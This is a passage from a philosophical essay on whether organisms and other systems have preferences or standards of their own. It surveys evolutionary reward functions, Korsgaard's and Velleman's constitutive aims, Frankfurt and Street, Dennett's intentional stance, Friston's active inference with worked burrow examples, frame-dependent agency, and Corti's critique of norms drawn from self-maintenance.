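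These departures help because the agent is limited. It has to learn by trial and error that drinking in one corner lets it eat in another, and a small penalty for thirst gets it to the water sooner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that well-chosen inner rewards can improve a limited agent's performance as its designer measures it. So if selection does install preferences, we should expect them to differ from reproductive success even when they work well.

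Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by checking every candidate on a list, with no population, births or deaths. Their experiments show which preferences selection would favour if it could reach them, but not whether it would reach them.

### Selection as a standard or a filter

The experimenters chose the fitness function in those experiments, so the standard was theirs. If they had counted hungry steps instead, the same search would have found a reward function that kept agents hungry. Ackley and Littman's simulation has no such function. Mitchell and Forrest call fitness there "endogenous" because it emerges from everything that happens to an agent during its life. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have since run a much larger world of this kind, with 10,000 agents on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. According to *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*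 (John, 2026), the agents came to gather resources over long distances, though nobody had trained them on explicit goals or rewards.

Natural selection resembles these worlds more than it resembles Singh and colleagues' search. It consists of some organisms leaving more descendants than others. When a species dies out, biologists look for a cause in its climate or its predators and don't conclude that selection has made an error. By the test that separates a thermostat from a river, then, selection has no standard. It filters organisms as a sieve filters stones, and any preference for large stones belongs to the sieve's builder.

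This supports the weak inheritance claim, since every preference that selection installs comes from a long line of earlier structures. It counts against the strong claim, because a process without a standard produced the first preferences. Someone could defend the strong claim by arguing that selection ranks organisms by fitness, but would then have to say which earlier standard produced that ranking.

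Selection may be only a filter, but supporters of the selected-effects account argue that its products have standards, unlike the stones in a sieve, because stones don't reproduce. A stone stays in the sieve because of its own size, whereas a heart exists because of what earlier hearts did. But reproduction may not be enough to supply a standard. In the 1960s, the American biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put strands of viral RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. Over many transfers, the strands lost most of their length, because shorter ones were copied faster. Shortness was selected for its effect on copying speed, so on the selected-effects account an unusually long strand has something wrong with it. If standards come from self-maintenance instead, nothing can go wrong for any of the strands, because the experimenters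 supplied the enzyme and the raw materials, and the strands did nothing to keep themselves in existence.

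## The case that being an agent commits one to a standard

Natural selection can explain why a woman wants the last slice of cake, but she still has to decide whether to eat it. She can reflect on the craving and leave the cake for her brother. Some philosophers think that anyone who can do this is already committed to a standard. They think the standard has authority over her because she acts at all, and that this authority doesn't depend on a designer, an ancestor or an observer.

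### Constitutive aims

A *constitutive aim* is an aim that something must have to count as a certain kind of activity. Chess is the usual example. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) considers a player's reasons for sacrificing a pawn. These reasons depend on the aim of winning, since the sacrifice is pointless unless it helps to win the game. They don't depend on the player's temperament, because anyone without that aim isn't playing chess. Even a father who wants his child to win must play towards checkmate, even if only weakly, because if he moves the pieces at random he is no longer playing.

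If action has a constitutive aim too, the standard it sets applies to all agents, whatever else they want. Such an aim is harder to show for action than for chess, which, as the philosopher Katsafanas points out, is a game defined by its rules, with clear criteria of success. A chess player can also stop playing, and critics ask why anyone should be an agent at all.

### Korsgaard on stepping back

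The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard first gave her version of the argument in lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), and later developed it into a theory of action. It has five steps:

1. A self-conscious being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it.
2. She then can't act until she treats something as a reason, even if it is only the impulse itself.
3. Reasons are general. If being tired is her reason for going home, it is also a reason on other occasions that are alike in the relevant ways, so she is acting on a principle.
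4. When she acts on a principle, she determines what she does, and no single impulse determines it for her.
5. By acting on principles, she therefore makes herself into one agent, and a movement that played no part in this wouldn't be her action.

The fourth step depends on a view of the mind that Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, calls the Constitutional Model. On this model, passion proposes an action and reason decides whether to take it, much as a parliament votes on a bill, so the action belongs to the whole person. On the rival Combat Model, which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are separate forces struggling for control, and the stronger one produces the action.

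In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the rest of the person does. Korsgaard answers that nobody can abstain, because someone who resolves to stand still has chosen to stand still. This is convincing for a person who is wondering what to do, but less so for someone driving home by habit, who hasn't raised the question.

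Nagel also asks why the decision must rest on general reasons. Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees an interesting title in a bookshop window and goes in, meets a friend who invites him for a beer, gets a headache from the noise in the bar, and goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. Jeremy followed his desires all evening and accomplished nothing. If he always acted on the desire of the moment, she argues, there would be no difference between Jeremy acting and his desires acting in him. The example shows that an agent needs something more lasting than an impulse. But a plan to study until ten would have been enough to organize his evening, and it's not obvious that such a plan has to be a principle for all similar evenings.

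Nagel's remaining question is how the reflective self determines what its reasons are. Korsgaard thinks they come from our *practical identities*, the descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as being a nurse or somebody's friend. A nurse who abandons a patient to catch an early train acts against her own idea of who she is. She could give up nursing, but she couldn't give up every identity and still have reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts must value her own humanity, her nature as a being who needs such identities, and therefore other people's humanity too.

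In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard goes further and claims that only morally good action can make someone a unified agent. According to *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, she must then explain how immoral action is possible. She compares immoral action to a badly built house, which is still a house although it lets in the rain.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying to the lectures, raised the harder case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He steps back from his impulses, acts on principle and may well be more unified than most of us. Korsgaard conceded that his code gives him real obligations, though she thought he would abandon it if he reflected far enough. If he would keep it even then, her argument supports a requirement to have principles much better than a requirement to have any particular ones.

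### The parallel with animals

Korsgaard thinks animals constitute themselves too. She takes from Aristotle the idea that a living thing's form is the arrangement of parts that lets it maintain itself. A giraffe eats leaves, and this keeps it the kind of creature that eats leaves. Its instincts serve as its principles by determining what it responds to and how. If what it is doing threatens its body, it feels pain and has to do something else, and she describes this pain as the perception of a reason. Humans have instincts too, but because we can question them, they no longer determine what we do, and we need principles instead.

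Korsgaard uses the parallel to answer a puzzle about her own theory, which is that a person seems unable to make herself into an agent unless she already exists to do it. But a giraffe doesn't exist before it starts maintaining itself, and Korsgaard thinks a person is likewise making herself for as long as she exists. Like the circle of self-maintenance, this explains how an agent lasts but not how the first one arose.

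Korsgaard's parallel between animals and agents is weakest when it comes to failure. A giraffe that stops maintaining itself dies, whereas Jeremy loses some unity but wakes up the next morning with the same memories, the same friends and the same examination to sit. Korsgaard needs this loss to matter to him as much as death matters to an animal, but plenty of people live cheerfully with a good deal of disunity.

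### Velleman on making sense

David Velleman, another American philosopher, agrees that action has a constitutive aim but doesn't think this aim can simply be to act rationally or find the right thing to do. If the only object of a game were "winning", with nothing that counted as a win, there would be no game. Action likewise needs an aim that one can state without mentioning success.

Velleman uses belief as his model. Someone who believes it will rain regards "it will rain" as true, but so does someone who assumes it for the sake of argument or imagines it in a daydream. Only the believer regards it as true with the aim of getting it right. Evidence therefore gives anyone who has beliefs a reason for belief, while a daydreamer who ignores the forecast isn't being irrational. The aim needn't be conscious, since it can belong to the mechanisms that form the belief.

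To find the corresponding aim of action, Velleman compares two catches. In one, a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out before you realise what is happening. In the other, an older child calls "Here, catch!" and throws the glass to you. Both movements have the goal of saving the glass, but only the second is a full action, because you know you are going to catch the glass and this knowledge helps to cause the catch. In his view, people have an inclination to be in conscious control of what they do. This inclination holds a movement back until they accept that they are about to make it, then adds its force to whatever motive they already had.

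Velleman later described this aim as self-understanding. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) imagines someone crying uncontrollably who then realises what she is crying about and settles down to have a good cry. Grief is her motive throughout, but after the realisation she also cries because crying makes sense to her. If she couldn't think of a reason for her tears, they would taper off.

In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark (2014) doubts that one aim covers all actions. When he cooks shrimp Alfredo, he may need to understand what he is doing about shrimp Alfredo, but that doesn't give him a general aim of making sense. Velleman replies that a person choosing between cooking and going out can't yet have an aim specific to cooking. To choose the one that makes more sense, she needs an aim that applies to both. This is a good reply if people do choose that way, but someone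 might instead choose what she expects to enjoy and understand herself well enough afterwards.

As evidence, Velleman cites experiments on cognitive dissonance in which people come to believe what researchers have induced them to say. He calls such effects perhaps the most robust finding in social psychology. That claim now looks too strong. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's position, but those who felt free to refuse shifted no more than those who didn't, although dissonance theory predicts they would shift more.

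Velleman says more than Korsgaard about where the aim that turns behaviour into action comes from. He explains it as our general drive to understand the world, applied to ourselves. Curious monkeys seem to have something like that general drive, so natural selection could have supplied the aim, and an animal could have it before becoming an agent, as Velleman's account requires. Even if the drive is real, a bully who knows he is a bully makes perfect sense to himself when he bullies, so the drive leaves a lot open about how to act.

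### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's objection

Harry Frankfurt wanted to know what makes one desire more truly a person's own than another. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own has moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. By endorsing the craving he has made it his own, although he couldn't have resisted it. The third addict doesn't care which of his desires wins.

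Frankfurt calls a desire to take a drug a first-order desire. Wanting that desire to move you to act is a *second-order volition*. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton may be clever about getting what he wants without ever considering whether to want it. Frankfurt puts all non-human animals and very young children in this group.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is just another desire. It adds one more desire to the addict's conflict without showing why that one should count as what he really wants. He might be as indifferent to his second-order volitions as the wanton is to his cravings, and a third-order desire would raise the same question.

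Frankfurt had anticipated this. He wrote that when someone identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go any higher. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared the commitment to checking a sum. A person who gets the same answer several times can reasonably stop, because she is confident that more checks would agree. He added in "The Faintest Passion" (1992) that being satisfied with one's desires means having no urge to change them, which is not itself a further desire.

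This reply ends the regress about which desires are a person's own. Her satisfaction is a fact about her, not another desire that she might or might not endorse. But the reply doesn't show that she has good reason to act on those desires. A sum has a right answer regardless of how confident the person checking it is, and Frankfurt's account provides no comparable standard for desires. A pill that removed the unwilling addict's objections would leave him satisfied, but it wouldn't give him a reason to take heroin.

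Watson distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson identifies a person's standpoint with the ends and principles she would defend when calm. She can reject some of these, but only on the basis of others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint.

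### Street on contingent starting points

The American philosopher Sharon Street accepts that people can judge their values only by other values. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), she argues that something is a reason for a person if their judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny by the rest of their judgments about reasons. Some rules are part of what it is to value something. If a man says he is determined to catch the last train, knows he must leave now, and sees no reason to leave, he isn't determined to catch it. But rules like this only connect a person's values with one another and don't tell them which values to start with.

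Street therefore rejects Korsgaard's claim that every agent must value humanity. Someone who sets aside all her values and then asks whether to value anything has no standard left for answering. Street compares this to asking whether the Empire State Building is taller, without saying taller than what. She accepts the unwelcome result that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people, would have no reason to stop. Most people feel sure he would have a reason, but on her view that feeling reflects their own values rather than his.

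On Sharon Street's account, standards get their authority from within the standpoint of someone who already has values, and the origin of that standpoint is a matter of history. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argues that natural selection has strongly influenced the content of human values. If we had evolved to live more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for. Her account is compatible with the weak inheritance claim, and it gives people who have values a way to revise them one at a time.

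### Which systems could be agents

None of these accounts gives a bacterium a standard. A cell can't reflect on its swimming or ask whether swimming makes sense, and it makes no judgments about reasons that could be compared with each other. So the accounts can't replace self-maintenance or natural selection as explanations of why starving is bad for a bacterium.

Korsgaard, Frankfurt, Velleman and Street disagree about more complicated animals. Korsgaard's giraffe acts and has a standard that it can't question. Frankfurt's dog has desires and may even deliberate, but none of its desires is more its own than the others. By Velleman's test, a dog that jumps for a ball has a goal and good coordination, but whether its jump is a full action depends on whether the dog has any drive to understand what it is doing. Street's account could cover the dog if the dog feels in some way that things are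 called for.

But none of them requires an agent to be biologically alive. Frankfurt says that members of a new species could be persons, because personhood depends on the structure of the will.

Children become agents gradually, with other people's help. P. F. Strawson pointed out in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that parents have to treat young children partly as responsible people before they are, so that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." A girl whose father asks her why she hit her brother may not have had a reason until he asked. She learns to step back from her impulses because somebody keeps asking her to, and by the time she can do it alone, she has also picked up many of her family's values.

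## Accounts that read preferences off what a system does

Some philosophers and scientists think a system has a preference if describing it as having one is a good way to understand and predict what it does, regardless of what the system is made of or how it came about. When a father treats his small daughter as having reasons, for example, they think what matters is how well this helps him understand and predict what she does.

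### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can calculate its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We can assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take what he calls the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We start by assuming that it wants survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and freedom from pain, and any stranger want needs a special explanation.

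Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. The method works on people, but also on clams and apple trees. We can predict when a clam will open its shell by treating it as waiting until it is convinced that the danger has passed. Where spring storms come late, growers can choose apple varieties by treating some as more cautious than others about concluding that spring has arrived.

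Dennett's intentional stance seems to predict a lectern's behaviour too. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays where it is, and it does. If a correct prediction were enough, everything would have preferences. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the stance. We already knew it wouldn't move, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit.

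This answer seems to make preferences depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without attributing preferences to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict our behavior in the same way, by calculating the movements of every particle on Wall Street. Perhaps, then, we have preferences only relative to observers as limited as we are.

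Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they see that he wants to buy the shares, they won't see that he could have ordered them by countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett therefore denies that preferences are a fiction. He thinks we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is "perfectly objective". He had earlier called his position "instrumentalism", which means treating a theory as a useful tool and not as the truth. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to think the label was a tactical error.

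### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea more exact. Suppose a printer fills ten rows of ninety dots with alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, but makes 20 random mistakes. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so we can list the mistakes in about 200 bits, and we need only a few more to describe the alternating blocks. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description. If the printer gets half the dots wrong, the list of mistakes is so long that the description saves nothing, so there is no longer a real pattern.

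On these accounts, a preference is a pattern in what a system does that lets us describe its behavior briefly and predict what it will do next. "She wants to be home by six" is much shorter than a list of a woman's movements on a hundred evenings, and we can also use it to guess what she will do if her train doesn't come.

More than one such description can fit the same system. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, and they may even disagree about whether she will take her own life. Over the years the two accounts predict her behavior about equally well, and each man treats his failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real preferences. Most other accounts can still be ruled out, because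 they would predict her behavior far worse than either of these.

He expects rival descriptions to be a practical problem mainly for simple systems. A thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism makes its goal a warm room. If we gradually added the ability to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other tasks. This may be why it is hard to say whether a bacterium's standard ranks sugar or food, since a cell that can only run or tumble behaves much the same on either description.

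Dennett explains what it is to have a preference but leaves open how a system came to have one. He thinks selection tends to preserve behaviour that a good designer would have chosen, which helps explain why the stance works so often. But if lightning assembled a copy of Ella in a swamp, the stance would work on the copy as soon as she walked away. By Dennett's definition, the copy would have preferences even though she had no designer or ancestors.

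### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats a preference as a kind of expectation. His *free energy principle* holds that a system which keeps itself within its usual range of states behaves as if it were avoiding surprise, and *active inference* applies this principle to perception and action. If a system's model gives an observation *o* the probability p(o), its surprise is −ln p(o). An observation with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.3.

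Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly. As *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* explains, the theory therefore works with a quantity called *variational free energy*:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here *s* is a hidden state of the world, q(s) is the system's working guess about that state, and p(s|o) is what the system should conclude from its observation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. F is therefore never less than the surprise, so a system that keeps F low also keeps its surprise low.

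F concerns an observation that the system has already made. To choose an action *a*, it compares the *expected free energy* of its options, which is the sum of two terms called risk and ambiguity:

G(a) = D[q(o|a) ‖ p(o)] + Σ q(s|a) H[p(o|s)]

The first term, *risk*, is the divergence between the outcomes the system predicts if it takes the action, q(o|a), and the outcomes it expects of itself, p(o). Those expectations serve as its preferences. The second term, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the system's observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the sum averages it over the states the action might lead to. Ambiguity is high for someone feeling for a coin in thick gloves, because a coin and a button feel alike.

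Suppose an animal expects to be warm with a probability of 0.9, and must choose between a sunny burrow, which is warm with a probability of 0.8, and a shaded one, which is warm with a probability of 0.3. If the two burrows are equally ambiguous, only the risk matters. For the sunny burrow it is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04,

and for the shaded one it is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03.

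The animal therefore chooses the sunny burrow. An animal that expected warmth with a probability of only 0.1 would choose the shaded one:

| Burrow | Risk if expected warmth is 0.9 | Risk if expected warmth is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Shaded | 1.03 | 0.15 |

The formula takes a preference as an input but does not determine what that preference is. Likewise, a traveller can satisfy the axioms of decision theory whatever order she ranks her holidays in.

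Expecting an outcome also differs from wanting it in the decision theorist's sense. A third burrow that is always warm would have a risk of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 for the first animal, worse than the sunny burrow's 0.04, but an animal that simply preferred warmth to cold would choose it. A supporter of active inference could reply that the animal learns nothing from an outcome it knows in advance, or could raise the animal's expectation of warmth to nearly 1, which makes the always-warm burrow the best of the three.

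### The dark room

If organisms avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and never leave it. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated this objection and concludes that perception and action must be for something besides reducing surprise.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* sets out Friston's reply that the objection confuses how unpredictable an agent's states are in themselves with how surprising they are given the agent's own model of the world. A dark room is very predictable, but a human's model gives a low probability to sitting in one for days. If that probability is 0.05, the surprise is about 3.0. For an animal that expects darkness with a probability of 0.9, the surprise is about 0.1. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment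 systems* suggests that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

The reply answers the objection, but by putting everything that distinguishes people from bats into their prior expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* traces those expectations to learning and to natural selection, which could have given us our aversion to dehydration. So active inference describes how a standard guides behaviour, and other theories have to explain where the standard comes from. In a model, the researcher supplies the standard. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a laboratory task in which people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. It may make sense to model these people without any preference about the direction, but a model of an animal in its natural surroundings needs preferences.

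Learning creates a further difficulty. After a year in a dark cell, a prisoner fully expects the next day to be dark, but he doesn't want it to be. So the theory has to distinguish the expectations he revises when he gets new evidence from those he keeps whatever happens. But an expectation that no evidence can change, and that leads him to look for a way out, is hard to tell apart from a desire.

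### Whether the free energy principle explains self-maintenance

Friston argued in 2013 that his principle also captures autopoiesis. He considered systems with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside passes. For instance, if two people communicate only by letter, the letters form a Markov blanket between them. Friston argued that a system with such a blanket will appear to maintain itself if it settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes.

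In 2022 Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer objected that this resemblance to autopoiesis is superficial. A cell produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, but a system can have a Markov blanket without producing anything. They also objected to the steady state, because living things keep developing and can acquire new norms as they do. A caterpillar that becomes a moth doesn't return to its old range of conditions. They didn't claim to have proved the two theories incompatible.

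Some supporters of the principle reply that it is too early to call the theories incompatible. Others concede that the principle in its general form applies to pebbles as well as organisms, and have tried to express precariousness and closure in its terms to distinguish the two. If that works, the mathematics will be useful for describing living things, but precariousness and closure will distinguish a system with a standard from a pebble.

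### Agency as relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices made by whoever is describing it. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency into four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that establishing each one requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*. The boundary is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that we may count a stick as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

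Abel and colleagues claim that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal "depends on a reference point whose choice is arbitrary". Any system that produces outputs can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees can be described as aiming to do so, and a rock can be described as aiming to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to separate meaningless goals like these from meaningful ones, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

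They support this with a result about inferring rewards from behaviour. Suppose we watch an agent and ask which reward function it is maximising. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every way of behaving then earns the same amount, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Doubling every reward in a function that fits gives another that fits, because doubling amounts to changing the unit of utility and leaves the agent's best choices the same.

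The problem gets worse if the agent might make mistakes. A chess player who keeps winning may be trying to win and playing well, or trying to lose and misjudging every move. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to choose between two such explanations, because a perfectly rational planner with one set of rewards and a perfectly irrational planner with the opposite set are about equally simple to specify.

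These results show that behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function, but not that the choice of a further principle is arbitrary. The zero reward fits everything the agent has done, but it would have fitted any other behaviour too. It therefore predicts nothing, and by Dennett's test it does even worse than attributing to a lectern the desire to stay put. Abel and colleagues mention a description's usefulness as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but leave open which principles are defensible. They present their case as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof.

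Even when some properties depend on the frame we choose, others don't. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it from the roadside or from another car, but whether the two cars collide is the same in both frames. Ashby's claim that no organisation is good in itself also makes goodness relative, but to the context a machine is actually in, which we can't change by describing it differently.

### Scrambling what a system knows

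Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to find what matters to a system without assigning it a goal from outside or consulting its history. A system carries information about its surroundings when the two are correlated. Kolchinsky and Wolpert ask how much of this information the system needs to keep existing. To find out, they scramble the correlations and measure how much viability the system loses over a chosen period.

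They illustrate the test with three cases:

- If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year than if we had left them alone.
- If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, they will be about as strong an hour later as they would have been anyway.
- If we move birds that have hidden food to forests chosen at random, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within a year.

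By this measure, only the birds' information has much value to its owner. The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food but swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

The method can also separate useful information from useless information. Suppose a bird remembers which of four trees holds its food (2 bits) and which of eight flowers grows near its nest (3 bits). If scrambling the memory of the flower wouldn't affect the bird's survival, then only 2 of its 5 bits of information about its surroundings are meaningful in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense.

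Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test distinguishes a bird from a hurricane, though both depend on a flow of energy. But it takes continued existence as the standard and counts information as meaningful only if it serves that standard. Even if the bird loved looking at the flower, the test would count those 3 bits as meaningless. Viability is also hard to measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat low entropy in a system's states as high viability, because a system spread widely across states can't have a high probability of being in one of the few in which it survives. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, since a bird frozen solid also stays in a narrow range of states.

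Abel and colleagues could add that the researcher still chooses where the system ends, how long to wait and which starting conditions to consider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge these choices and suggest making them objectively, by looking for the boundary, period and starting conditions that give the most meaningful information.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. This test doesn't assume that a system's goal is survival. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the flow, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

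Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it heads left. Now suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, it should head left in order to slide right.

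The test also distinguishes what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse were equally likely to get cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to keep adjusting to the ice, so it cares about its position only because of the cheese. Nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so by this test the cheese is what the mouse ultimately wants.

This conclusion depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add a variable for whether the cheese nourishes the mouse, and find that the mouse ignores cheese that doesn't. Cheese would then be a means to the goal of nourishment. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables in the model, and Abel and colleagues cite this to support their own view. But once we have chosen the variables, the mouse's behaviour determines the answer, and we learned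 something new about the mouse by adding a variable.

The test gives a less intuitive answer for simple devices. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of a machine-learning system that stops learning after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

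A bacterium may be in the same position as the thermostat. If a mutation reversed a cell's response to sugar, the cell might swim away from food until it starved, while selection restored the correct response among its relatives over many generations. By this test, the adaptation would then belong to the lineage, not the cell. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks the starving cell has a standard of its own. It is also odd because selection only filters organisms and has no goal.

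### What would favour one frame over another

Whether one frame is better than the rest is partly an empirical question, because rival frames can lead to different predictions about cases that nobody considered when choosing them. Suppose one biologist describes a bacterium as seeking food. Another treats the cell and the drop of water it swims in as a single system, and describes that system as evening out the sugar. Both descriptions fit a cell that swims towards sugar and eats it. We could test them by blocking the cell's ability to use sugar, or by offering it a different food. As elsewhere in science, we would have reason to prefer a description that keeps predicting what happens over one that needs a new exception each time.

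Kolchinsky and Wolpert's proposed search would be another test. If searches that started from different boundaries and periods all settled on the cell's membrane, it would be hard to argue that the boundary was arbitrary. If they settled on many unrelated boundaries, Abel and colleagues' view would look much stronger. And if two descriptions remained equally good under every intervention we could make, as Brown's and Jones's might, we couldn't choose between them by experiment. Anyone who still thought one gave the system's real preferences would need a reason that didn't come from its behaviour.

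Dennett suggests a possible reason of this kind for systems that can describe themselves. He argues that a being which observes and makes predictions can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards itself. When Ella reads the menu, she has to decide what to order, so she can't just wait to find out whether Brown or Jones is right. This gives her own point of view a role in her choices that no outside description has. But she can be wrong about what she wants, so her point of view doesn't always settle which description is true, and a bacterium has no such view of itself.

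## Whether what keeps a system in existence is thereby good for it

Two biologists could agree on every prediction about a bacterium, including that it will die without sugar, and still disagree about whether dying is bad for it. One thinks the cell's death would be a failure, while the other thinks it would just be something that happens, like a puddle drying up. They disagree about whether we can infer what the cell ought to do from what keeps it going.

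### From "it would cease to exist" to "it ought"

People who ground standards in self-maintenance reason that a cell must take in sugar to keep existing, and that it therefore ought to. In 2023 the philosopher Luca Corti argued that no norm follows from this need, though he accepts most of the reasoning that leads up to that step. He agrees that an organism has closure, meaning that its parts depend on one another for their production or upkeep, and that what would destroy an organism doesn't depend on who is watching.

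Part of the trouble is the word "must". A cell that must take in sugar can still fail to, so the necessity is conditional. The cell has to take in sugar if it is to survive. Conditions like this can be stated for anything. The air has to get warmer if a snowman is to melt, but air that stays cold doesn't violate any standard.

Corti's own example is rain:

1. Rain can exist only if the sun warms the water.
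2. So if the sun did not warm the water, there would be no rain.
3. So the sun ought to warm the water.

The first two statements are true and the third is absurd. Yet the sun fits the definition of a constraint, since it makes the water evaporate and the evaporation leaves the sun unchanged.

A defender will object that the example leaves out something special about organisms, because the sun doesn't depend on rain, whereas a cell's enzymes and ribosomes depend on each other. Corti therefore repeats the argument with two parts that produce each other. If the first stops working, the second will disappear, and then so will the first. This is a real difference between a cell and the weather, but it is a causal one. If "no sun, no rain" doesn't tell us what the sun ought to do, then learning that the dependence in a cell runs both ways doesn't tell us what the cell's parts ought to do.

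Perhaps the norm comes from explanation instead, and a part ought to do whatever explains its presence. For example, an enzyme's contribution to the cell helps explain why the enzyme is there. Corti replies that this explanation also consists entirely of causes.

### What "existence" could mean

Corti tries several readings of "existence" to see whether one of them supplies the missing norm:

- It could mean *being produced*. An enzyme then ought to work because otherwise the cell would stop making it.
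- It could mean *being maintained*. The enzyme then ought to work because otherwise it would not last.
- It could mean *being conceivable*. Some theorists, following Rosen, describe closure as a structure outside time, in which no part makes sense without the others.
- It could refer to *the whole organism* and not to each part, since a person can lose her sight and live.

The first, second and fourth readings change what depends on what, but they describe only causes. The third has a different problem. A wife has a spouse by definition, but it doesn't follow that she should stay married.

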